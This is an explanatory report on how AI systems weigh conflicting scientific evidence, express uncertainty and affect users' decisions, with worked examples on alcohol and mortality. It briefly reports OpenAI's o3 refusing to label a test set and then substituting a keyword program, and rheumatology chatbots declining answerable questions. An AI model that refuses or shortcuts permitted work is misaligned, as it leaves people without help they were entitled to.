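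The reviewers' conclusions seem to conflict. The National Academies' *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025) concludes that moderate drinkers have lower mortality than people who never drink. It defines moderate drinking as up to two drinks a day for men and one for women, with 14 grams of alcohol in a drink. Shield and colleagues concluded that the risk of dying from alcohol begins at low levels of use.

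| | National Academies | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths counted | All deaths | Deaths from diseases and injuries that alcohol affects |
| Method | Pooled eight observational studies | Combined published risks for each condition with American death records |
| Comparison group | People who never drank | People who never drank |
| Main result | 16% lower mortality among moderate drinkers | A 1 in 1,000 risk of dying from alcohol above 7 drinks a week, and 1 in 100 above 9 |

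The eight studies in the first review had 572,421 participants, so chance is unlikely to explain the 16% difference (the 95% interval runs from 13% to 19%). Bias is a greater concern, and the committee rated the risk of it as serious. The studies adjusted for age, smoking, exercise and social class, but moderate drinkers may still have been healthier for other reasons, and people often misreport how much they drink. Two studies that the committee rated at low risk of bias were not among the eight. Five of the eight compared people who averaged less than one drink a day with people who never drank, so the result shows little about two drinks a day.

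The committee nevertheless rated the certainty of the evidence as "moderate", in a table with the same headings as GRADE. Under GRADE's usual rule, observational studies with a serious risk of bias would rate lower. But GRADE also lets assessors start observational studies at "high" if they examine bias with a detailed tool, and lowering that rating by one step gives "moderate". The rating therefore depends partly on where the assessors start. In 2020, an advisory committee that reviewed an earlier decade of studies called the evidence for much the same comparison "limited".

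The thresholds in the second review are less precise than they look. For men, the level of drinking that carries a 1 in 1,000 risk could be anywhere from less than 1 drink a week to 13.5. Shield and colleagues give this range in the body of the draft but not in its summary. The table shows their estimates of the net number of deaths alcohol causes over a lifetime per 1,000 people, with 95% intervals. A negative number means alcohol prevents more deaths than it causes.

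| Drinks a week | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16 (−47 to 11) | −15 (−34 to 6) |
| 7 | 2 (−29 to 29) | 0 (−19 to 22) |
| 14 | 39 (10 to 70) | 41 (18 to 63) |

The harm is clear at 14 drinks a week, but at one drink a week the best estimate is a benefit, with an interval that includes harm. The draft found no significant net benefit at any age, and among people under 40 it found harm from even one drink a week, though the absolute numbers were mostly small. So it neither confirms nor rules out the benefit that the other committee reported for light drinkers.

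The two methods also handle confounding differently. If moderate drinkers are richer or fitter than people who never drink, they will have lower death rates from many causes, including ones unrelated to alcohol. The first method counts deaths from those unrelated causes, while the second leaves them out. But the second method still relies mostly on observational studies of each disease, which can be confounded in the same way.

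Genetic studies offer another kind of evidence. Some people inherit gene variants that make them drink less. Because inheritance is largely a matter of chance, comparing people with and without these variants is less likely to reflect differences in wealth or other habits. Shield and colleagues didn't include genetic studies in their calculations, but they note that such studies found no protection against heart disease, diabetes or the most common kind of stroke at low levels of drinking. This is a good reason to doubt that light drinking prolongs life, though the genetic method also relies on assumptions.

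A model can't resolve the disagreement by checking reputations either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some members of the National Academies panel had financial ties to the alcohol industry, while the industry called the other study ideologically driven. A user may reasonably want to know about both, but neither shows which estimate is right. The dietary guidelines published in January 2026 don't resolve it, because they advise Americans to drink less without giving a daily limit.

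There is more agreement about cancer. In *The big fight over alcohol recommendations*, Nestle (2025) points out that the National Academies found a higher risk of breast and colorectal cancer among moderate drinkers, and the Surgeon General linked alcohol to at least seven types. A good answer to the question about mortality could therefore be:

> Heavy drinking shortens lives, and even moderate drinking raises the risk of some cancers, including breast cancer. Experts disagree about whether people who average less than one drink a day live longer than people who never drink. A 2024 review by the National Academies found that moderate drinkers had 16% lower mortality, but they may have been healthier for other reasons. A 2025 draft federal report found no significant overall benefit, and clear harm at two drinks a day. The possible benefit is too uncertain to be a reason to start drinking.

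A system with only one of these reviews in its library could have given a confident answer with an impeccable citation, but the answer would have depended on which review it had.

### Sorting conflicts by their cause

To tell whether experts disagree, a model has to work out why its sources differ. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) divides search results into five groups. In the first, the documents agree. In the second, they give different answers that are all correct, such as several good places to see puffins, and the model should combine them. In the third, some documents are out of date, and the model should use the newer ones. In the fourth, some are wrong, and the model should disregard them. In the fifth, the documents report conflicting opinions or research results, and the model should describe the disagreement without taking a side.

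The researchers had experts label real search results in this way, then tested how models responded to them. The models often handled the conflicts badly. Asking them to identify the type of conflict before answering improved their replies considerably, but the replies could still be much better.

A model can mistake a disagreement between sources for an update. The two alcohol reviews came out a month apart, and a model that treated the later one as a replacement would discard the earlier one for no good reason. A model can also make the opposite mistake and present an old guideline and a new drug approval as two sides of a debate. Dates and publishers help with these cases, but a model needs some knowledge of the subject to tell a wrong source from a dissenting one.

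### Why counting papers fails

When a model retrieves conflicting research results, the simplest way to weigh them is to count the papers on each side. The academic search tool Consensus does this with its coloured bars. The method fails when weak studies are easier to produce than strong ones.

Suppose twelve small observational studies each find 20% fewer deaths among people who take a supplement (a relative risk of 0.80), while three large randomised trials find no difference (a relative risk of 1.00). A chatbot that counts papers could report that 80% of studies support the supplement.

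Statisticians normally give more precise studies more weight. They work with the logarithm of the relative risk and weight each study by 1/SE², where SE is its standard error, a measure of how much the result could vary by chance. If the small studies each have a standard error of 0.10 and the trials 0.05, the weights are:

Observational studies: 12 × 1/0.10² = 1,200

Trials: 3 × 1/0.05² = 1,200

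The logarithm of 0.80 is about −0.223 and the logarithm of 1.00 is 0, so the pooled result is

(1,200 × −0.223 + 1,200 × 0) / 2,400 ≈ −0.112

which is a relative risk of about 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 0.93. Each trial now counts for four times as much as each small study, but the supplement still appears to prevent 11% of deaths, and the result is statistically significant.

The calculation treats the studies' errors as random, so that they cancel out as studies accumulate. If health-conscious people are more likely to take the supplement, all twelve observational studies will be wrong in the same direction, and adding more will make the wrong answer look more certain. The three trials alone give a relative risk of 1.00, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.06. A good answer would report that the trials found no benefit and probably rule out a large one, and explain why the observational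 studies looked more promising.

A model has to judge each study's methods as well as its size. A trial isn't automatically better evidence than other kinds of study, since it can be too short or enrol the wrong patients. The GRADE framework requires assessors to consider these problems one by one, and a designer could have a model do the same before it answers.

Models have not been good at telling when evidence is thin or experts disagree. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) introduced MedEvidence, a test based on 100 systematic reviews, in which experts gather the studies on a question and assess them together. The researchers gave 24 models the same studies and asked what the studies showed. The best models matched the experts' conclusions just over 60% of the time. All the models were less sceptical of low-quality findings than the experts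 were, and extra training on medical knowledge lowered their accuracy. Because the models received the relevant studies, poor retrieval can't explain the result. The models date from 2025, so the best systems now probably do better.

### Training on expert grades

Even when a question has no established answer, a developer can check a model's rating of the evidence against the rating experts have published.

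In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) tested whether models can tell how confident experts are in a claim. They used IPCC reports, where many sentences end with a confidence level in brackets. They collected 8,094 of these sentences, hid the labels on 300, and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

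The best model without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the experts' label 48.7% of the time. Three educated people with no expertise in climate science did so 36.2% of the time. RoBERTa-Large, a much older and smaller model with 355 million parameters, reached 53.7% after being fine-tuned on the other 7,794 sentences. With only 300 test sentences, each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so RoBERTa-Large's lead could be due to chance. Still, training on expert-graded examples brought it at least close to one of the leading models of Gemini 2.5 Pro's time.

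Nearly all the models overestimated the experts' confidence, especially for statements that the experts had rated low or medium confidence, where users most need a warning. Longer reasoning didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with short reasoning, fell to 35.7% with longer reasoning, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum.

Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. The IPCC's reports are online with their labels, though, and the researchers don't mention checking whether the search simply found the original sentence. Looking up an official grade is a good way to answer a user, but it doesn't show that the model could grade evidence that nobody has graded.

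Even without search, a model may be able to guess the grade from a sentence's wording. OpenAI's o3 declined to label all 300 sentences at once and, after repeated requests, wrote a short program that assigned grades by keyword, such as "high" for "very likely" and "medium" for "suggest". The program scored 40.7%, not far below the best models. Such a program would not work on an abstract that states a weak result confidently.

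### Do newer models recognise compelling evidence?

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this problem by using experimental results instead of expert opinions. It draws on published biological data for 96,000 test and training cases. Each case states a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces a gene's activity in a line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that an experiment it hasn't seen supports the hypothesis.

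Half the hypotheses were supported, so a forecaster who always said 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not score significantly better than that. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, they would still rate the supported one higher about three quarters of the time, but their probabilities were too low overall.

The test's design may partly explain this. Most hypotheses about a random drug and a random gene are false, so there was some reason for a model to give low probabilities if it hadn't been told that half the hypotheses in the test were true. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

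Igoe and colleagues also measured how far each new result moved a model's estimate. They define the weight of the kth result as

wₖ = logit(pₖ) − logit(pₖ₋₁), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here pₖ is the model's probability after the kth result and pₖ₋₁ its probability before. They compared these weights with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported. A slope of 1 means the model's changes were the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means they were too large. For Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model answering without reasoning, the slope was 0.13. If it moved from 50% to 80% after one experiment, a change of about 1.39 on this scale, the evidence would have justified a change of only 0.13 × 1.39 ≈ 0.18, to about 54%. Claude and GPT also overreacted, but less.

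The models also misjudged which results were relevant. With the drug data, Claude favored broad summaries of a drug's effects over specific measurements that biologists considered more informative. Similarly, a model might rely on a general article about a drug instead of a trial in patients like the user.

Training versions of Qwen3-30B to predict the outcomes, with rewards for accurate probabilities, helped a good deal. The best version scored 0.177, and another had a slope of 0.89. But a model trained on two of the three fields and tested on the third kept only 26% to 70% of the improvement in its score. Its overall level of confidence remained sensible, but it lost much of its ability to tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. The improvement that did carry over may be partly due to every field having an even split between supported and unsupported hypotheses.

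These results suggest that a model trained to weigh gene experiments may not be able to weigh nutrition studies. The researchers work mainly for Edison Scientific, which develops AI for research, but they have released their data and trained models so others can check the findings. The test used short, standardised results, whereas real papers are longer and harder to compare.

### Summaries that drop the qualifications

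A model can find the right study and weigh it correctly but still overstate its findings. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the source, for example, when "the drug reduced symptoms in the patients studied" becomes "the drug reduces symptoms".

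Most of the models produced such conclusions even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though all the models tested are now old. The researchers suggest lowering the setting that controls how random a model's wording is, and testing models for this fault before release.

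Readers notice changes in wording as small as a verb tense. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each conclusion took one of three forms, such as "statins reduce", "statins reduced" or "statins might reduce" the risk of heart problems. Laypeople judged the first, unqualified form to be more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, in 50 sets of ratings each, rated it higher still. If a chatbot's ratings reflect what it learned about such sentences in training, this may help explain why it writes so many of them.

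People drop qualifications too, so the text a model retrieves may already overstate the evidence. When a journal published the federal alcohol study in 2026, Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *New Research Links Even Low Alcohol Consumption to Cancer, Heart Disease* quoted Keyes as saying that "no protective effect of drinking was observed even at low levels". Further down, the same release makes the weaker claim that there was no *significant* protective effect. In the draft, the best estimate for one drink a week was 16 fewer deaths per 1,000 men, but it was too uncertain to establish a benefit. A model that summarised only the quotation would present an inconclusive result as a finding of no benefit.

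A designer can guard against this by making the model record who took part in a study and how large and how uncertain the effect was, then checking that the answer includes these details. This would lengthen some answers, but a phrase such as "in a trial of thirty adults" is short.

### False balance and false consensus

A model that looks for disagreement can overstate it. Almost any settled question has a few dissenting papers, and a model told to present all sides may give them the same weight as the consensus. A parent could then wrongly conclude that scientists are divided over whether vaccines cause autism. Vetting sources reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because journals have published papers in favour of homeopathy.

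The opposite danger is false consensus, in which a model presents the majority view as the only one despite a serious minority view. Training encourages this. In *Consensus machines*, the climate scientist Hausfather (2025) explains that pretraining gives common answers a high probability and rare or newly emerging answers a low one. Later training teaches the model to give one good reply where it could have given several. He points out that the resulting "consensus" reflects what is common in the data, not a vote of experts.

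Hausfather thinks this is mostly good for the public. Someone who doubts climate change can easily find a website that supports that view, whereas even Grok, whose developer has tried to adjust its politics, usually gives the scientific answer on climate and vaccines. He is probably right about settled scientific questions. But the same tendency works against a correct finding that is only a few months old, because frequency alone doesn't show whether a claim is rare because it is wrong or because it is new.

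The leading developers have written rules about both dangers. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to describe significant viewpoints fairly, especially those supported by reliable sources. It also tells them to explain how much support each view has and give it attention in proportion, so that an opinion without factual support doesn't get equal space. OpenAI ranks giving no answer above a hedged wrong answer, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one.

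Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should avoid false balance and state the conclusion plainly, even if some people won't like it. Claude should also match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body.

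The two companies want much the same answer on vaccines and autism, and probably on moderate drinking. They differ more on what a model should do when the official position looks wrong. OpenAI's rule depends on reliable sources, so a model could report a dissenting view published in a good journal. Anthropic's rule gives the model more freedom to reach its own conclusion. That freedom is valuable if the model weighs evidence well, but Igoe and colleagues' results give some reason for caution. Both documents describe what the companies want their models to do, but they aren't evidence that the models do it.

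For a system restricted to reputable sources, reporting a serious dissent is safer than asking the model to overrule an official body. Deciding which dissents are serious is difficult. A model could check whether the dissenters have data that others can examine, whether specialists outside their group take the argument seriously, and whether later studies have answered it. The doubts about light drinking easily pass these checks, but the claim that vaccines cause autism fails because large studies have found no link.

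A dissent that passes still shouldn't automatically get half the answer. The model can say which view most experts hold, give the minority's best evidence, and explain why the majority isn't persuaded. It should also mention when people could follow the minority's advice with little effort or risk. In the dispute over whether COVID-19 was airborne, for example, opening a window would have done little harm even if the dissenting scientists had been wrong.

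## Do people who use such systems judge and decide better?

A chatbot might correctly warn a woman that it isn't sure whether a cough medicine is safe with her heart tablets. The warning helps if she then asks a pharmacist, does nothing if she skips over it, and does harm if it makes her ignore correct advice the chatbot gives next.

Studies of these effects measure trust, reliance or the quality of people's final decisions. Trust is how reliable people consider a system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether people act on the system's answers, and it is appropriate when they accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. The quality of the final decision also depends on what people do after rejecting an answer, since someone who rightly rejects one may have no better source.

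### Less trust is not better judgement

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. The table compares what a user might accept if the chatbot never hedged, attached the same hedge to every answer, or hedged mainly on its wrong answers. The numbers are invented.

| Hedging | Answers accepted | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
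| None | 90 | 54 | 36 | 60% |
| Same hedge on every answer | 60 | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| Mainly on wrong answers | 62 | 50 | 12 | 81% |

Users seem to trust the two hedging chatbots almost equally, but only one helps them tell right answers from wrong. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, describes the difference with two terms from signal detection. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes sound answers from unsound, and the criterion is how readily the person trusts answers in general. Hedging every answer in the same way changes only the criterion.

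That change is never the best outcome for her. With the scoring from the Icelandic comparison, she gains 1 point for each right answer she accepts and loses c points for each wrong one. If she accepts a share a of the answers, whether they are right or wrong, her score is

a × (60 − 40c)

She should accept every answer if c is below 1.5, because the bracket is then positive, and ignore the chatbot if c is above 1.5. Lowering a from 0.9 to 0.6 always leaves her worse off than one of those two policies would. But the calculation assumes that she does nothing after rejecting an answer. If she looks the matter up instead, even a poorly targeted hedge can help, though checking takes some time.

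### What people do when a chatbot is unsure

In an early experiment, from September 2023, researchers gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, with links to sources, and everyone could search the web. The researchers chose the questions so that Copilot was right on four and wrong on four. For some participants, they added doubt to some of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems like").

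| What participants saw | Agreed with Copilot's answer | Own final answer right | Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | Willingness to use it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | | |
| Answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.90 | 3.25 |
| Some impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 4.00 | 3.36 |
| Some first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.86 | 2.91 |

People were about nine percentage points more accurate when the system expressed doubt in the first person than when it expressed none, a statistically significant difference. Impersonal expressions of doubt produced a smaller gain that was not significant. People's beliefs about the system's trustworthiness hardly changed, so a questionnaire on those beliefs alone would not have shown the benefit.

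The stated doubt seems to have helped by making people check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported using their own web search for 34.1% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23.0% of those that didn't. The doubt can't have helped much by showing people which answers were wrong, because the researchers describe it as poorly calibrated.

In an exploratory analysis, Copilot's expressions of doubt seemed to help participants' accuracy more than they hurt it. First-person doubt raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when Copilot was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when Copilot was right. Impersonal doubt had larger effects, raising accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when Copilot was wrong and lowering it from 94.8% to 83.1% when Copilot was right.

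Participants who saw no AI answers did best. The system was built to be wrong half the time, so this doesn't show that people would do better without today's chatbots. It does show that a wrong answer can keep many people from finding the right one themselves. On the questions Copilot got wrong, people without it were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who saw its answers with no statement of doubt.

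### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Expressions of doubt should help users more when they reflect the model's actual confidence than when they appear regardless of it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 native English speakers in the United States in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study (UC Irvine, 2025).

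Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence, which participants never saw, from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer as more likely only 59% or 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly erred by believing the models too readily.

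Longer explanations raised participants' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. This could be a problem for a system meant to describe the evidence in detail, since readers might find a thorough account of weak studies convincing merely because it is long. However, the explanations in the experiment were arguments for an answer, and an explanation of why the evidence is weak may affect readers differently.

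Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants were more confident in an answer when its explanation sounded surer. They were also better at judging which answers were right when the wording matched the model's confidence. But no participant used a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence throughout a session. The researchers simulated this by showing people all three levels of wording, whatever the model's confidence, and afterwards keeping only the responses where the two matched.

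Better judgement of the answers did not lead to better decisions. Participants also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and matching the wording did not change their accuracy. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39%. They could often recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know the correct one.

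Participants in the Copilot experiment could search for the answer, which probably explains much of the difference. A warning is most useful when it comes with a next step, such as reading a source or asking a person.

Kubsch argues that prior knowledge matters too, since people notice a suspicious claim by comparing it with what they already know. He would therefore train people to evaluate AI answers. A warning built into one product doesn't protect people who use another. His account is theoretical. Steyvers and colleagues found no good evidence that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic judged the answers better, although people's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor substitute for a test of it.

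### The same doubt in different words and languages

A developer also has to choose how to word each hedge, and similar phrases can have quite different effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), researchers measured how often people would rely on an answer depending on its opening phrase.

| Opening words | Share who would rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
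| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

Chance could account for some of the surprising 28-point gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain", because all the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses to each phrase. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. It means that a developer who attaches "I'm not sure" to an answer with a 60% chance of being right will lead nearly everyone to reject that answer.

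How often a confidently worded answer is wrong can also depend on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) first had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and told them to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. About 15% of the answers that GPT-4o worded with strong certainty were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin.

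GPT-4o's phrasing followed the conventions of each language. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases expressed doubt, whereas in Mandarin 80% expressed strong certainty. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual speakers difficult geography questions, each with only the opening words of an answer, and asked them to choose between relying on the answer and looking it up. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, presumably because Japanese speakers hedge so often out of habit. This extra reliance cancelled out the benefit of GPT-4o's more cautious wording in Japanese.

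Participants never saw the answers, so the experiment measures only responses to wording. Still, a company that has adjusted its hedges to suit English speakers can't assume that a translation will have the same effect. Numbers may work more consistently across languages than phrases, but the experiment did not test numbers.

Rathi and colleagues also point to earlier work in which people relied on plain statements even more than on statements with words such as "definitely". People can therefore overtrust a model that never uses such words, because they are likely to take an answer as certain when it leaves out the doubt.

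### Do references make people check, or only reassure them?

A restricted system usually cites its approved sources, which a reader can in principle open. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people about how they look for health information online. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for it, only 12 said they cross-checked what they were told, and 30 said they followed the advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines and health websites, so these users seem to have been less inclined to either follow a chatbot's advice or verify it.

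Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, describe earlier experiments in which a citation raised people's trust in an answer even when the source was irrelevant. But people who opened a mismatched source trusted the answer much less.

Sohn and colleagues tested whether people would check a chatbot's sources more often when it said it was unsure. In a pilot study in Seoul, six people answered quiz questions with the help of a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Each answer had a "View Source" button, which led either to a page that supported the answer or to an unrelated one. Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers that began "I'm not sure" and for 30% of those without stated doubt. After opening a source, they accepted 58% of the answers when they found that it matched and 16% when they found that it didn't.

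A rise from 30% to 70% is large, but the study had only six participants, and its other figures are puzzling. They imply that participants accepted practically every answer with an unrelated source they hadn't opened, but only about 62% of those with a matching source they hadn't opened. This difference is hard to explain, since participants hadn't seen the pages in either case. The researchers also reported acceptance by whether the source matched, not by whether the answer was right. The pilot therefore provides modest evidence that doubt leads people to check sources, but none that it leads them to the right answers.

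Even when people receive detailed evidence, they may not act on it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that divides a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each one with evidence from the source papers. It marks claims that the papers don't support and points that the answer leaves out. In a study, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA edited two texts that a model had written about four papers on Mars exploration, using the interface for one text and ordinary citations for the other.

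Trust in the model, on a seven-point scale, averaged 4.22 with ordinary citations and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a significant difference. To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how much of the model's draft people left alone:

reliance = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced) / (length of the longer version)

People distrusted the model more with PaperTrail than with ordinary citations, but they edited its text no more. The average score for how much of the draft they left unchanged was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations. Someone who replaces 75 words of a 300-word draft scores 0.75.

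Participants may still have heeded the warnings, since a person who checks a paragraph and finds it correct should leave it alone, and nobody graded the final texts for accuracy. But their comments suggest that many did too little checking. They had about twenty minutes for each task, the system was slow, and more than half mentioned the lack of time. One admitted to finishing without reading any of the papers. Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable than the ordinary interface.

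Under other conditions, sources can help people decide when to rely on an answer. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, whereas sources that people could verify made them less likely to accept wrong ones. Whether sources help may depend on how much effort it takes to check them. Someone in a hurry can quickly read a linked sentence that supports an answer, but a link to a forty-page guideline is not much better for them than no link.

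### Trials of medical decisions

In quiz experiments, little depends on the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a decision that people really face. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios from a set of ten, and asked them to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as whether to call an ambulance or see a family doctor. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source.

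When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure. In their public summary, the researchers go a little further and claim that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. For choosing a course of action, the trial shows only that the chatbots gave no advantage.

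Much of the knowledge was lost in the conversations between people and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the exchanges and found that people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, according to Nature Asia (2026). The models also sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information.

The models could already name the conditions when they had the full description, so limiting them to vetted sources would probably have done little for someone who forgot to mention a stiff neck. A model that asked about the missing details might have helped more. Asking is also a way to express uncertainty, though a different one from adding "I'm not sure" to an answer. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

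Access to a chatbot doesn't guarantee that doctors make better decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal references, including UpToDate, a medical reference vetted by editors. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. Many doctors evidently relied on it too little and didn't take up good suggestions, whereas warnings are meant to prevent people from relying on a model too much.

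None of these experiments separates the effect of restricted sources from that of stated doubt. The studies of wording left the sources alone, and the two medical trials used general chatbots. A trial could separate them by assigning people at random to four versions of a system, with open or restricted sources and with or without stated doubt. Suppose the share of good decisions came out like this:

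| | No stated doubt | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Open web | 50% | 56% |
| Restricted sources | 54% | 57% |

Restricting the sources would add 4 points and stating doubt would add 6, but together they would add only 7 instead of 10, because they would prevent some of the same mistakes. A company that tested only the combined system against an ordinary chatbot would measure a 7-point gain and might credit all of it to the restricted sources.

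### What could caution cost?

A careful system can withhold help that someone needs. The German rheumatology chatbots declined to answer 45 questions that they could have answered from their guidelines, and in the Copilot experiment people made less use of correct answers when these were worded with doubt. These studies didn't follow people afterwards, so whether anyone's health has suffered is conjecture. The risk is presumably greatest when time is short. A system whose library contains nothing on a poison can still tell a parent to call the emergency services, and designers should make sure it does.

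Declining to answer protects people from errors only if they stop there or find a better source, and some might turn to a less careful system instead. Suppose a chatbot declines 20 users' questions, of which it would have got 12 right and 8 wrong. If all 20 users then ask another chatbot that gets 10 right and 10 wrong, they end up with 10 wrong answers instead of 8.

The evidence that people would leave such a system is indirect. First-person doubt lowered willingness to use Copilot from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, but impersonal doubt did not lower it. In another experiment, 156 people played the word game Codenames with help from a model, and they trusted it most when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty, regardless of its accuracy. Moderate hedging may therefore put few people off. Most users surveyed by Ashkinaze and colleagues said they would use a chatbot less if it failed to favour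 reliable sources, which also suggests that a careful system could keep its users. But these are stated attitudes, and it is not known how many people actually switch after a refusal or what they switch to.

A "trusted sources" label could lead people to trust answers more than they should. In experiments, irrelevant citations raised trust and longer explanations raised confidence, so a label may well have a similar effect, though this is an inference from similar cues. The label can be true even when the answer misdescribes its source, as some of the legal research tools did with real court cases. It could also discourage people from opening the references because they assume somebody has already checked them.

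A designer could test this cheaply by showing two groups the same mixture of right and wrong answers and including the label for only one group. If the label raised acceptance of the wrong answers as much as the right ones, it would not help people tell them apart, just as a uniform hedge does not when it lowers acceptance of both. A narrower label, such as "This answer draws on the 2025 national guideline, and nobody has reviewed the summary", might cause less misplaced trust, but that also needs testing.
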